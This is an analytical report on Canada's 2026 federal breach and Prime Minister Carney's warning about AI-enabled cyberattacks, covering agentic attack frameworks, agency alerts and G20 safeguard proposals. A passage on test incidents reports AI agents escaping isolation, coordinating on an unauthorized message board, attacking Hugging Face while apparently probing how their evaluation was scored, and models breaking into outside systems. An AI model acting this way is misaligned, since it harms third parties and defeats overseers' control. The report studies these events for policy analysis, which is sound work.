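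A week later, on June 4, Carney launched the national AI strategy, which a news release from the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) presented as a way to spread the benefits of AI to everyone. In his speech, he said AI "could be weaponised against us". In the official transcript, *Prime Minister Carney launches Canada's new national artificial intelligence strategy* (Prime Minister of Canada), the line ends a passage about Canada's reliance on foreign suppliers for computing power, cloud services and data storage. He compared the danger to what can happen with financial payments and supply chains. He was worried that a foreign power could use Canada's dependence as leverage, for instance by cutting off a service, although the line sounds like a warning about cyberattacks when read alone.

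The other dangers he listed that day were deepfakes, unsafe chatbots, disinformation and threats to privacy. He brought up national security when he argued that a Canadian language model would allow Canadians' data to stay under Canadian law. He did not warn about break-ins at government departments, but he promised to expand Canada's AI Safety Institute so that it could evaluate models and track emerging risks, which might include the models' usefulness to hackers.

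The problem of dependence became concrete eight days later, on June 12, when Anthropic took its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline to comply with a Trump administration order barring foreigners from using them. Carney was in Ireland that weekend, on his way to a G7 summit. He said that nobody had done anything wrong but that Canada would be wrong not to "diversify" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). "It is never a good idea to have one option," he said.

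The episode matters more for cyber defence than Carney's remarks that day suggested. Canada had just joined Anthropic's program to give defenders early access to a Mythos model, so a decision in Washington could in principle affect how quickly Canadian officials find flaws in their own systems. He treated the episode mainly as a lesson about trade and technology, and linked it to his goal of doubling exports to countries other than the United States.

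Carney's last dated warning before the disclosure came on November 18, when he called the lack of global governance on AI an "enormous risk" (Euronews, *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’*, 2026). This lends some support to his claim on December 1 that Canada had been pushing for international safeguards. His promise in June to make child safety standards a priority at the G7 summit was much narrower.

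Officials had probably noticed some of the unauthorized activity on federal networks by the time Carney gave his November warning, since they said on November 30 that they had been detecting it for several weeks. It is not public whether anyone had told him. He cannot have had the export-permit breach in mind, because Global Affairs Canada did not learn of it until a week after the warning.

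## The evidence that AI is increasing cyberattacks

On December 1 Carney said that developments in AI would increase threats like the one to his government. He later added that the threat had changed "quite dramatically" within six months, or since about the start of June. Evidence that AI-enabled attacks were already growing, and that the causes are likely to last, would support his forecast but not prove it. His remark about the past six months is easier to test, because the second half of 2026 included a series of incidents, official alerts and accidents during tests of AI systems.

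### Three attacks in the autumn

The European Commission, the European Union's executive branch, detected an attack on October 22 and confirmed it four days later after an initial investigation, according to Xinhua's *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October* (2026). It took several applications offline and had restored most of them by November 19, when its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, first discussed the attack publicly. Martin (2026) wrote in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* that the attack had reportedly disrupted the Commission's personnel systems for more than ten days. The disruption affected payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation.

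Regnier said on November 19 that investigators had found no evidence of a breach affecting Commission staff as a whole. Four days later, the Commission warned users of the EU Academy, a website with courses for people outside the EU institutions, that attackers had taken personal data including names and email addresses. It was still investigating how many people were affected, according to ABC News' *European Commission warns EU Academy users of data leak after AI-driven cyberattack* (2026). The two statements are compatible because most Academy users are not Commission staff, but anyone who heard only the first would have underestimated the loss.

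Regnier said the attackers had used a publicly available AI tool but declined to name it. POLITICO reported that CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the EU institutions, had identified the tool as ARTEX, the framework behind many of the autumn's attacks. In a blog post on November 4, CERT-EU itself said only that it was "highly likely" that attackers had used ARTEX in activity within the group of institutions it protects, and it did not confirm any attack on the Commission. POLITICO's report is fairly good evidence, because investigators who can name a tool have usually found some trace of it, but nobody has published the traces.

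Then, on November 17, an unknown party got into an internal system at Bell Canada, one of the country's largest telecommunications companies, according to Nichols (2026) in *Telecom giant Bell says “agentic threat actor” accessed customer information*. Bell emailed its customers about it on November 23. The intruder may have accessed names, postal and email addresses, phone numbers, account numbers, and the date and amount of each customer's last payment. Bell said the intruder had not reached credit card or banking details. But a fraudster who knew the amount of a customer's last payment could convincingly pretend to be Bell.

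Bell blamed an "agentic threat actor", meaning an attacker that used AI agents, but did not explain how it knew. BNN Bloomberg's *Bell investigating agentic cyberattack that exposed customer information last week* (2026) reported that Bell said it had given other organizations, including the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, technical signs of the intrusion to look for on their own networks. So Bell had some evidence that specialists could examine. The company also said that two unrelated cyber incidents had occurred that week, which could easily be mistaken for one campaign.

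Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays state pensions and welfare benefits, took its online services down as a precaution after an incident on Thursday, November 26. By Saturday it had confirmed that the incident was a deliberate cyberattack, according to ABC News' *UK's biggest-spending government department hit by a cyberattack* (2026). By Monday the services had been unavailable for four days, and nobody could make or update a claim online. The department continued to pay benefits and pensions. It said it had no evidence that the attackers had taken customers' data, according to Bot Mutiny's *DWP Cyber-Attack Enabled by AI, PM Burnham Says* (2026), which relayed reporting by the Guardian.

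The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the "speed and nature" of the activity indicated the use of AI tools. Later in the same answer, he said that the government was "confirming" an AI-enabled attack. His office said only that day that the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, pointed out that Burnham did not explain whether AI had helped human hackers or had carried out the attack itself.

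Speed alone is weak evidence of AI use, because attackers have used ordinary automated programs to probe websites and guess passwords for decades. The "nature" of the activity could be much better evidence if it means that the intruder adapted to what it found in a way that a fixed program could not, but Burnham did not elaborate. Of the three cases, the Commission's therefore has the strongest public evidence and Britain's has the weakest.

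### Alerts from six countries

Several national agencies published alerts in the last ten days of November. Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre said it had confirmed its first attacks in which an AI agent helped carry out the intrusion. The attacks affected organizations and operators of critical infrastructure in at least two sectors, according to *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026). Italy's agency had observed AI agents working in parallel, without human help, to compromise large numbers of systems within hours. It said the software gave less experienced attackers a reach that is seldom possible with traditional hacking, which depends on the attackers' own skill and resources.

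Claudia Plattner, who heads Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, made a forecast much like Carney's, but a conditional one. She said that if autonomous attacks become available "at bargain prices", "we may have to prepare for an avalanche of new cyberattacks". The cost of running such an attack is therefore useful to watch.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks shortly before the one on the Department for Work and Pensions. It also stressed that the attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness.

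The American alert draws on the broadest range of cases. It comes from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends the US government's civilian networks. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) names five frameworks: ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI. CISA had responded to "numerous" incidents involving such software at federal civilian agencies, at state, local, tribal and territorial governments, and at operators of critical infrastructure. Canada's Cyber Centre is the only outside contributor that CISA credits. The alert is dated November 30, the same day the Canadian government disclosed its intrusions.

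Like the Cyber Centre, CISA found that attackers' techniques had changed only in speed and scale. It added that the frameworks do not change which vulnerabilities attackers target. Most of its advice therefore matches the Cyber Centre's, but it also tells organizations to put fewer systems on the internet and to divide their networks so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the rest.

A few recommendations do respond to the automation. CISA told defenders to look for sudden bursts of activity and disabled security tools. Like the Cyber Centre, it recommends that each organization name in advance the people authorized to contain an attack. It adds that organizations should also approve and test the containment steps beforehand.

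The FBI started a public campaign called Countershift at the same time. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) described it as a six-step approach to making organizations more resilient and getting them to report intrusions sooner.

These alerts are not all independent findings. CISA's alert refers readers to the Canadian, British and FBI publications and to blog posts by Google and Microsoft. The FBI and the Cyber Centre both give a figure of under three hours for some intrusions, in such similar terms that they may be describing the same cases. But the Swiss, Italian and American agencies each reported attacks that they had confirmed, observed or responded to themselves, which is good evidence that the problem was real and widespread by November.

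### What the counts can show

The most direct figure for growth comes from companies that help breach victims. They told Reuters they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the past month than a year earlier (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*).

That is a large increase, but the figure covers only one month, and a single widespread software flaw can cause a temporary rise in breaches. It also covers only victims who went to these companies for help. Reuters was reporting on overwhelmed firms that turned victims away, so some of the growth at one firm may come from victims another could not take on. Most importantly, the figure includes breaches of every kind, so it fits Carney's claim that threats are growing but does not establish how much of the growth is due to AI.

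CISA declined to say how many federal agencies had suffered attacks involving the frameworks. Greig lists many recent breaches at American institutions, including the departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture, the CIA and the FBI. Otto links only some of the recent American breaches to the frameworks, naming those at the CIA, the Treasury and the College Board, the nonprofit that runs university entrance tests. The Canadian cases are just as mixed. The accounting firm KPMG in Canada, Staples Canada and a school district in British Columbia also suffered breaches in November, and Nichols notes that AI use had not been confirmed in all of the year's prominent cases. Counting every breach reported that autumn as AI-enabled would greatly overstate the number of such attacks.

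The timing of disclosure can also make growth look more sudden than it was.

| Victim | Attacked, or first detected | Made public | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | October 22 | November 19 | 28 |
| Bell Canada | November 17 | November 23 | 6 |
| Global Affairs Canada (the NEXCOL breach) | November 25 | November 30 | 5 |
| Britain's DWP | November 26 | November 27 | 1 |

These four incidents began or came to officials' attention over a span of five weeks, but the public learned of all four within twelve days, so the late-November news made the rise look steeper than it was. The public count could also be too low. The Commission spoke only after POLITICO broke the story, and Regnier defended the delay by saying that publicity about defensive measures could make them less effective. That argument is reasonable, and other victims may have stayed silent for the same reason.

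Investigators also find more AI use once they know what to look for. The FBI described ARTEX to potential victims in mid-November, and the Cyber Centre followed on November 20. A company that would have recorded an intrusion as an ordinary break-in in August might record it as AI-enabled in December. This would raise the count of AI-enabled attacks even if attackers' behavior had not changed. It would not raise the total number of breaches, which is one reason to take the response firms' figure seriously despite its weaknesses.

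### What AI models have done in tests and in real attacks

Some of the clearest evidence of AI models' abilities comes from tests that went wrong. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent AI evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

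Anthropic had similar accidents, and by early September it had disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into outside systems. It disclosed the last one in the same week as a US security conference covered in *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says* (Starks, 2026). Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet.

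These episodes show that by the summer of 2026 leading models could break into real organizations' systems without a criminal operator guiding them. Because the episodes were accidents rather than measurements, they do not provide a success rate. The 700 agents attacked one company, so their number reveals little about how often a single agent would succeed alone. The agents also belonged to a leading AI company with enormous computing resources. A criminal with a free framework and a paid subscription to a commercial model has far fewer resources.

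The reports from real attacks are therefore more relevant to Carney's claims, though they are less precise. On November 17, Arghire (2026) reported in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* that Google's threat researchers had seen both state-backed groups and cybercriminals increasingly adopt generative AI, including frameworks that coordinate several agents. Microsoft found evidence that prominent Chinese state-backed groups had begun to use ARTEX. Both companies are well placed to observe attacks because they see a great deal of the world's network traffic, but they also sell security products and choose which cases to publish.

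Greig reports that, according to Amazon, Chinese hackers used Cairn while breaching several universities in Asia and allegedly discovered a "zero-day", a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, so defenders have no patch to install. If that is right, CISA's statement that the frameworks do not change which vulnerabilities attackers target is already slightly out of date. One alleged case does not overturn the general pattern, but more cases like it would change the nature of the threat as well as its scale.

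### Exploitation against patching

When a software maker announces a flaw and issues a patch, attackers start building an attack at the same time as defenders start patching. An organization is exposed for roughly the time it needs to patch minus the time attackers need to produce a working attack.

In an example with invented figures, a department takes seven days to patch a flaw and attackers take ten days to exploit it, so the department finishes three days before they can attack. If AI tools cut the attackers' time to two days and the department still needs seven, it is exposed for five days. It can patch faster, accept the risk, or take the system offline from the second day to the seventh. Going offline removes the risk from outside but causes a five-day outage, which would shrink to two days if the department could patch in four.

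The published figures for real attacks cover a later stage, when intruders are already at work, and they show an even wider gap. In the fastest intrusions the FBI reported, attackers gained privileged access in under three hours. The European Commission took four days to confirm the attack on its systems after detecting it. An attacker at the fastest pace could complete 32 such intrusions in that time, one after another, and the frameworks can run many at once. The comparison is a little unfair to the Commission, which took protective measures while it investigated. But officials disconnect systems on suspicion because a fast attacker will probably have finished by the time they are sure.

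CISA also advises organizations that cannot patch a system right away to consider removing it or protecting it in some other way. When Carney explained on December 1 that urgent repairs were forcing some services offline, he was therefore describing accepted practice. Much of the disruption the public noticed in both Ottawa and London came from officials' precautions.

Hurried repairs also cause problems. In October, the rush to patch PHP took some Canadian government websites offline and caused outages around the world. Larger failures occurred between November 11 and 17, when outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights nationwide, according to the Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (November 2026).

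The government and the companies said they had no evidence that a cyberattack had caused these outages or that the outages were connected, and Microsoft said its own outage had nothing to do with AI. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to patching, at a time when organizations were hurrying to fix flaws that AI had found. So AI can disrupt a government's systems even when nobody attacks them, by increasing the number of urgent repairs. The other November outages are not evidence for Carney's warning.

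Patching faster doesn't help against a zero-day, because attackers exploit it before a patch exists. Defenders then have to rely on keeping systems off the internet, limiting what an intruder can reach and noticing the intrusion quickly, which is perhaps the best argument for the more mundane measures on CISA's list.

### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, told the conference on September 10 that AI "hasn't created a new set of problems". He said it had exposed weaknesses that had existed for decades because organizations had neglected basic security. Jason Bilnoski, an FBI official, said there that the solutions were not new either.

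Cairncross's point mostly still holds, although he made it before most of the attacks described here became public. The British and American agencies made much the same point in November, after dealing with real cases. If attackers get in through old weaknesses, organizations can do something about the threat, and a government that suffers a breach cannot simply blame the technology.

But the argument is less reassuring than it seems, and Cairncross and Carney can both be right. A weakness does little harm if nobody exploits it, and many organizations have survived for years with unpatched software because attackers had limited time and better targets. Cheap automation removes that protection, so an organization can be in much greater danger in December than in June even if its own systems haven't changed.

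An AI model that finds flaws for an attacker can also find them for the company that wrote the software. The company has the advantage of having the source code and being able to test the program before releasing it, and one patch protects everyone who installs it. Canada joined Anthropic's Project Glasswing in June for this reason. Automated attackers can also be conspicuous, because the speed that makes the frameworks dangerous also produces the bursts of activity that CISA tells defenders to watch for.

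AI has sped up the discovery of software flaws more than the work of fixing them. Defenders still have to test the patch, schedule the interruption and install the update on old machines that may have no obvious owner. AI helps both sides find flaws faster, but defenders must patch every exposed system, while an attacker needs only one that they missed. This favours attackers as long as there are many old flaws to find and organizations are slow to fix them.

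Attackers' advantage might not last. Every flaw that developers fix is one fewer for attackers to use, and new software should contain fewer flaws if developers check it with AI before release. Cairncross seemed to have this in mind when he said that the United States and its allies were "buying time" for their systems to become more secure. He also warned that a country that falls behind in the race will find it much harder to catch up. Nobody knows how long the transition will take, but it will probably take longer for a government with late cyber security projects and about a hundred organizations to coordinate than for a large software company.

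### How far the evidence supports Carney

The claim about the past six months is right about how attackers work and how many people can attack this way. ARTEX, the framework at the centre of most of the alerts, was not publicly available in early June. Its developer released it in July, according to Martin. By November the FBI was warning that criminals and states were using it against government agencies and dozens of critical sectors. Switzerland confirmed its first intrusions involving an AI agent the same month. The tool went from having no public version to being used in attacks on several continents in about four months, which is a dramatic change for defenders.

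The underlying ability existed before June. In April, Canada's banking regulator had warned about a model that could find and exploit flaws, and in May Carney had talked about the cost of such models. The main change after June was that a free tool gave many more people similar abilities. The Commission had already disclosed two other cyber incidents, in January and March 2026, before the public version of ARTEX was available. If "the threat" means the weaknesses that let attackers in, the British and American agencies' findings suggest that it had hardly changed.

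The evidence is strong that AI-enabled attacks will become more common, at least in the near future. The frameworks are free, and both criminals and state-backed groups have started using them. Their use could still spread, because many criminals do not yet know how to use them. Ian Gray of Flashpoint, a company that monitors criminal forums, told Otto that people on Russian-language forums were asking for tutors and offering to work for free to learn. Gray was watching for paid services that would run the tools for the buyer, as happened with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Such services would bring the "bargain prices" that Plattner warned about. CERT-EU also expected the public availability of ARTEX to make attacks more frequent, faster and more likely to succeed.

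Less evidence supports the claim that cyberattacks of every kind will keep increasing because of AI. The 30% to 100% rise in breaches is some evidence for it, but that figure covers a single month and does not separate AI from other causes.

The evidence on harm is weaker still. In the three foreign and corporate cases, the losses known by early December were limited to contact details at the Commission's training site and contact and account details at Bell, with no known loss of customer data at the DWP. The victims had good reasons to describe their losses narrowly, and the investigations were not over. Even so, attackers who reach more organizations do not necessarily do more damage at each one. The evidence from 2026 suggests that defenders had not caught up by December, but it does not settle whether they can.

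## Carney's call for international cooperation

The day before Carney spoke, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI was in danger of advancing beyond human control and that countries urgently needed to agree on safeguards. Carney welcomed Burnham's plan on December 1. It is the only specific initiative that news reports mention in Carney's call for international cooperation.

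### Burnham's warning and the G20 plan

Burnham was answering questions from the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of other House of Commons committees. His main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. He said this "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He was relying on the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models. The institute believed, though it was not certain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. It also said current safety methods have "significant limitations" and nobody can yet reliably show they will work on more powerful systems, as summarized in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global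 action* (2026).

Burnham wants the G20, which Britain will lead in 2027, to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at its summit that November. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails for it:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
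- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays "out of the hands of bad actors".

Only the last few words deal directly with people like those who broke into Canada's export-permit system. The rest is mostly about how companies build and supervise their models.

Burnham's office also discussed the attack on Britain's welfare and pensions department, but as part of its work to keep people safe at home. It announced an investigation, a rapid review of every department's cyber defences and a national cyber plan due on December 9. This suggests that the British government treated cyber defence mainly as a domestic job and meant the compact for a different danger. The timing fits this reading, since Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported the plan for a global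 agreement on September 22, two months before the attack on the department.

The compact was at an early stage when Carney endorsed it. The AI Security Institute was to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham also offered other countries the institute's expertise, and Canada could accept that offer without waiting for a summit in late 2027.

### What Canada had proposed

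Carney's claim that Canada had been "pushing" for such safeguards is accurate if it refers to international cooperation on AI in general. During its 2018 presidency of the G7, Canada persuaded the other leaders to endorse the principles in the Charlevoix Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence. Later that year, Canada and France proposed an international panel of AI experts. The panel began work in 2020 as the Global Partnership on AI, with 15 founding members and a research centre in Montreal.

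Canada also joined efforts that other countries led. In 2023 it signed Britain's Bletchley Declaration with the European Union and 27 other countries, including the United States and China. The signatories acknowledged that the most capable AI models could cause serious harm and named cybersecurity as a particular concern. A year later, Canada's new AI Safety Institute became a founding member of an international network of such institutes.

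Canada's G7 presidency in 2025, when Carney hosted the leaders in Kananaskis, Alberta, gives his claim less support. In their statement there, "AI for Prosperity", the leaders promised to help governments and smaller companies adopt AI and to deal with its demand for energy. They also spoke of secure and trustworthy AI, but did not agree to limit how companies develop or release powerful models.

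Carney's remarks in 2026 were closer to Burnham's position, especially his November 18 warning about the lack of global governance. But he complained that rules were missing without proposing any. The word "pushing" fits what Canada did before Carney took office better than it fits his year leading the G7.

### Anand at NATO

On December 1, Anand said she planned to raise collective responses to cyber and hybrid threats at the next day's meeting of NATO foreign ministers, Caruso-Moro and Niari reported. Hybrid threats are hostile acts short of open war, such as sabotage, disinformation and cyberattacks.

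Anand was in Brussels that day and met NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte. According to Global Affairs Canada's *Minister Anand meets with NATO Secretary General* (2026), they discussed Canada's national security strategy, cooperation to strengthen resilience, and Arctic security. She also stressed working with allies to "call out Russia's destabilizing actions". The department's account does not mention the breach, so her comment about Russia does not indicate who was responsible.

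Russia also dominated the plans for the ministers' meeting. Rutte said the ministers would focus on Russia's "campaign of hostile actions" and that NATO was "imposing costs on Russia", according to The Brussels Times' *NATO ministers tackle escalating threats as focus sharpens on Russia and Ukraine* (2026). The Straits Times' *Rutte says 'desperate' Russia's aggression against NATO will not succeed* (2026) noted that Western governments had reported more sabotage, arson, assassination attempts and cyberattacks.

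NATO (2026) said the talks on December 2 covered Euro-Atlantic security, deterrence and defence, and support for Ukraine. Its summary is too brief to show whether the ministers agreed on anything new about cyberattacks. It is also unclear what Anand told them. She had announced a subject for discussion, but the reports of her plan do not mention a specific measure she wanted them to adopt.

NATO members had been discussing these threats throughout the autumn. In mid-October they met partner countries, EU officials and companies in Bucharest to share lessons from recent incidents, including cyberattacks, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO vows unity against Russia's hybrid threats despite growing sabotages* (2026). On November 18, a week before Global Affairs Canada discovered the breach, they met cyber security companies at NATO headquarters. NATO (2026) said they discussed how to keep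 the digital systems that collective defence depends on fully operational.

### Sharing warnings and fixes

Cyber agencies, software makers and security companies already cooperate every day by sharing what they learn about attacks. An organization that finds an intruder can record the addresses of the servers the intruder used, the files left behind and the order of the commands. Other organizations can then block those servers and search their own records for the same traces. People who find a new software flaw usually tell the maker privately first, so that a patch is ready before attackers hear about it.

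Canada's Cyber Centre shares information on cyber threats through the Five Eyes and contributed to the American guidance published on November 30. Sharing helps defend against AI-enabled attacks because attackers reuse the same tools and methods on many targets. Early warnings are also more valuable now that organizations have less time to respond.

This kind of cooperation was the most likely to have changed what happened in Canada. The European Commission detected its attack 34 days before Global Affairs Canada learned of the breach. If both attacks involved the same attackers or servers, technical details from the Commission could have helped Canadian officials find the intruders sooner or keep them out. But nobody has publicly linked the two attacks, and the Commission may well have shared such details privately.

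Canada already had general warnings from its own Cyber Centre. More warnings like these would probably have made little difference, because each department still had to check its systems and install patches.

Joint bulletins can also come too late, because agencies can take days to write and approve them, and a fast attacker may have finished by then. Computers can exchange technical details automatically and much faster, but only after a victim has noticed and reported an attack. Britain's planned Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but the government has promised only to review whether the bill should cover its own services, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Canada's Bill C-8 also leaves out federal systems like NEXCOL.

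### Naming and answering attackers

Allies can also respond together once they know who was behind an attack. Each government's intelligence agencies examine the evidence, and the governments then decide whether they are confident enough to accuse someone publicly. They can then impose sanctions, file criminal charges, expel diplomats or conduct cyber operations of their own. A joint accusation is harder to dismiss than one country's word, and it spreads the risk of retaliation among them.

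In July, NATO members jointly condemned Russia for "persistent malicious cyber activities" against allies and partners. The *Statement of condemnation by the North Atlantic Council* (2026), issued by NATO's main decision-making body, accused Russia of "leveraging its cyber ecosystem", a phrase broad enough to include companies and criminal hackers who help the state.

NATO also says it can do more than condemn. Rutte said in September that the alliance had a variety of responses to hybrid threats, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO says it is ready to counter Russian hybrid attacks* (2026). He added that governments wanting to send Russia a signal after each incident should give Ukraine more support. This would let allies respond to a cyberattack without launching one of their own. EU defence ministers also discussed that month whether they needed a NATO-style emergency procedure to coordinate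 against hybrid attacks, CNA's *EU debates need for NATO-style response to Russia 'hybrid attacks'* (2026) reported.

All of this depended on Canada identifying the attackers, which it had not done by early December. Joint accusations follow an attack, so earlier ones could have prevented this breach only by deterring the attackers. The July condemnation does not seem to have deterred Russia much, since Western governments were still reporting an increase in attacks months later. There might have been even more attacks without it, though nobody can measure that. If the attackers were criminals looking for something to sell, a NATO statement would probably matter less to them than the risk of arrest.

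Public AI tools also make attribution harder. Investigators often identify a group by its habits and custom software. When many groups use the same free framework, investigators who find ARTEX on a server learn little about who was using it. Allies can partly compensate by pooling evidence, because one country may have seen a server or a payment that another missed. For Canada, that private exchange may be more useful than the public statement that follows.

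### Safeguards on how AI is developed and released

Burnham's compact would be an agreement among governments about AI companies. G20 declarations are not legally binding, so each government would have to turn the compact into domestic rules or persuade companies to follow it voluntarily. The AI Security Institute's standards could give governments a common set of tests.

Such safeguards can affect cyberattacks because an agentic framework needs an AI model to direct it. Most of the strongest models run on their developers' own computers, and customers send requests over the internet. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests. The developer can also check incoming requests for signs of an attack, close the accounts responsible, and tell the authorities. Under the compact's guardrail on openness, developers would report such incidents quickly, and cyber agencies could pass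 the details on as warnings.

The compact was signed in November 2027, a year after the breach was discovered. Whether similar rules would have helped if they had existed earlier depends on which model the attackers used, if they used one at all. The company behind a commercial model might have noticed and stopped them, or at least kept records for investigators, but no company could have intervened if the attackers ran the model on their own machines. The Canadian government has not said which kind they used, and may not know.

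### Attackers beyond the reach of safeguards

Carney had warned about people who attack governments, but the plan he endorsed mainly sets rules for AI developers. The people most likely to break into a government network have the least reason to obey such rules. A hostile state can sign a declaration and still let its intelligence services continue as before, or secretly build models for them. Russia belongs to the G20, so the compact would need the signature of a government that NATO accuses of attacking NATO members.

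Freely downloadable models are a more practical problem. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. Users can retrain the copy to stop refusing requests, and the developer cannot monitor it or take it back. New rules could apply to future models, but nobody could recall the models already published or the copies of ARTEX.

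Supporters of safeguards reasonably reply that rules for the strongest developers can give defenders time even if they cannot stop every attacker. The best downloadable models are some months behind the best commercial ones. If companies keep a dangerous new ability away from attackers during those months, defenders can use it first to find and patch flaws. Anthropic's Project Glasswing works this way. By the time attackers get a downloadable model with the same ability, many of the flaws it could have found should already be patched.

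The reply is strongest for abilities that downloadable models do not yet have. A delay would offer less protection against attacks like those of the autumn, because the attackers mostly exploited weaknesses that defenders already knew about. The benefit of a few months' delay also depends on what defenders do with it, and a slow-moving government might get through only a small part of its list. The delay would be shorter if attackers stole a restricted model or found a way around its safeguards.

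Early access also depends on who controls the models. The American order in June that barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models was meant to improve security, but it shut out allies as well as enemies. An international agreement could protect defenders' access while limiting attackers', which would give Canada a practical reason to support the British plan. The four guardrails do not mention this protection, so Canada would have to ask for it.

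### Whether the G20 could agree

The G20 works by consensus, so the United States and China can each effectively veto a decision. In September, President Donald Trump wrote on social media that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, ABC News reported. The same month, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026).

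Trump's language had changed by November, when he met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen. He said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China, in its account, spoke of keeping AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). This closely resembles Burnham's principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems. A G20 declaration to that effect therefore looked possible, though neither government had committed to the British plan.

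Countries would find it much harder to agree on independent testing and limits on downloadable models. Testing would apply mainly to American companies, and the US government's own testing body receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget. Limits on downloadable models would heavily affect China, whose companies publish the best ones. Trump also treats AI as a race against China that the United States must win, so he has little reason to accept rules that might slow American companies.

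The easiest agreement to sign would be a general promise to keep AI under human control, but it would do little to prevent attacks like the one on Canada. Rules on who can use powerful models and when companies may release them would address Carney's warning more directly. He would need the United States and China to accept restrictions that neither had publicly agreed to by early December.

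## How the warning was received

Carney presented the breach as one example of a growing danger that countries should tackle together. Companies that had filed their export plans with the government were more concerned about who might now be reading them. Specialists mostly talked about what attackers could do with the files, and a technology writer pointed to weaknesses that auditors had found a year earlier.

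### Exporters and defence companies

Two company heads spoke to Trinh for a CTV News report published on December 5. Al Vigier of Caseway, the AI company with military contracts, called the information in the export-permit system "extremely sensitive" and told affected companies to expect "targeted phishing campaigns" powered by AI. Vigier therefore shared Carney's view of AI, but he focused on what criminals or spies would do next with the records. In his published remarks, he advised other companies and did not ask the government for anything.

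The head of a robotics company, whom CTV did not name, used stronger language than Carney, saying this was "a cyber war", not a cyberattack. The executive was frustrated that the government did not seem to understand how AI had changed the rules of engagement. Carney had just said that AI would make such threats grow, so the executive may have meant that the government described the danger well enough but did too little to protect companies from it.

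The executive worried about commercial losses as well as military ones. Companies spend years building supply chains and negotiating contracts, and a rival who sees the records benefits without doing that work. The executive also feared that continued attacks could stall Canada's plan to build its own defence industry. The government has committed a lot of money to that plan, since its Defence Investment Agency awarded more than $10.5 billion in contracts in the past year. The executive came closest to a demand by calling the protection of defence companies' information "an increasingly important dimension" of national security.

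Two executives are a small sample of the roughly 4,600 people and organizations affected. Vigier's company may not have lost anything, since it had not received a notice. Other exporters had good reason to keep quiet, because admitting that their files were in the breach would also tell customers that their names may have been in those files.

Global Affairs Canada had notified everyone on its list by the evening of December 1, but it did not publish the contents of the notices. In *Canada Cyberattack*, a commentary on the technology site iPhone in Canada, Quintet (2026) noted that the department had given no separate count of businesses. The department also had not said whether any of the files were classified, or how much each business would learn about its own records. Quintet wanted "a clear accounting" of what the attackers took, when officials knew, and what they were doing to prevent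 another breach.

Companies may also need those details for legal reasons. Wilson, writing for human resources managers, pointed out that employers have duties when a breach includes staff data. If a breach poses a real risk of significant harm, Canada's private-sector privacy law requires the organization to report it to the Privacy Commissioner and notify the people affected. An exporter would have difficulty judging that risk without knowing which documents the attackers accessed.

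Anand had addressed the companies' concerns in general terms before any of these remarks appeared. In her November 30 statement, published by Global Affairs Canada, she recognized "the concern it causes for those affected" and said the department "employs robust cyber security measures". According to Caruso-Moro and Niari, she said the next day that the department would release more information as it became available, but she gave no date.

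### Specialists and commentators

The Canadian specialists quoted that week talked mainly about consequences. Ali Dehghantanha, the University of Guelph researcher who called the files "a map for spies", told CBC News that they also offer "very convincing" material for scams seeking people's banking or credit card details, as Wilson reported on December 2. Brent Arnold, the privacy lawyer, discussed possible attacks on other agencies. In these remarks, neither endorsed or disputed Carney's emphasis on AI, and neither blamed old systems or slow patching. An expert in a CTV video posted with Karadeglija's report was closer to Carney, saying AI gives attackers "faster and cheaper" methods at scale.

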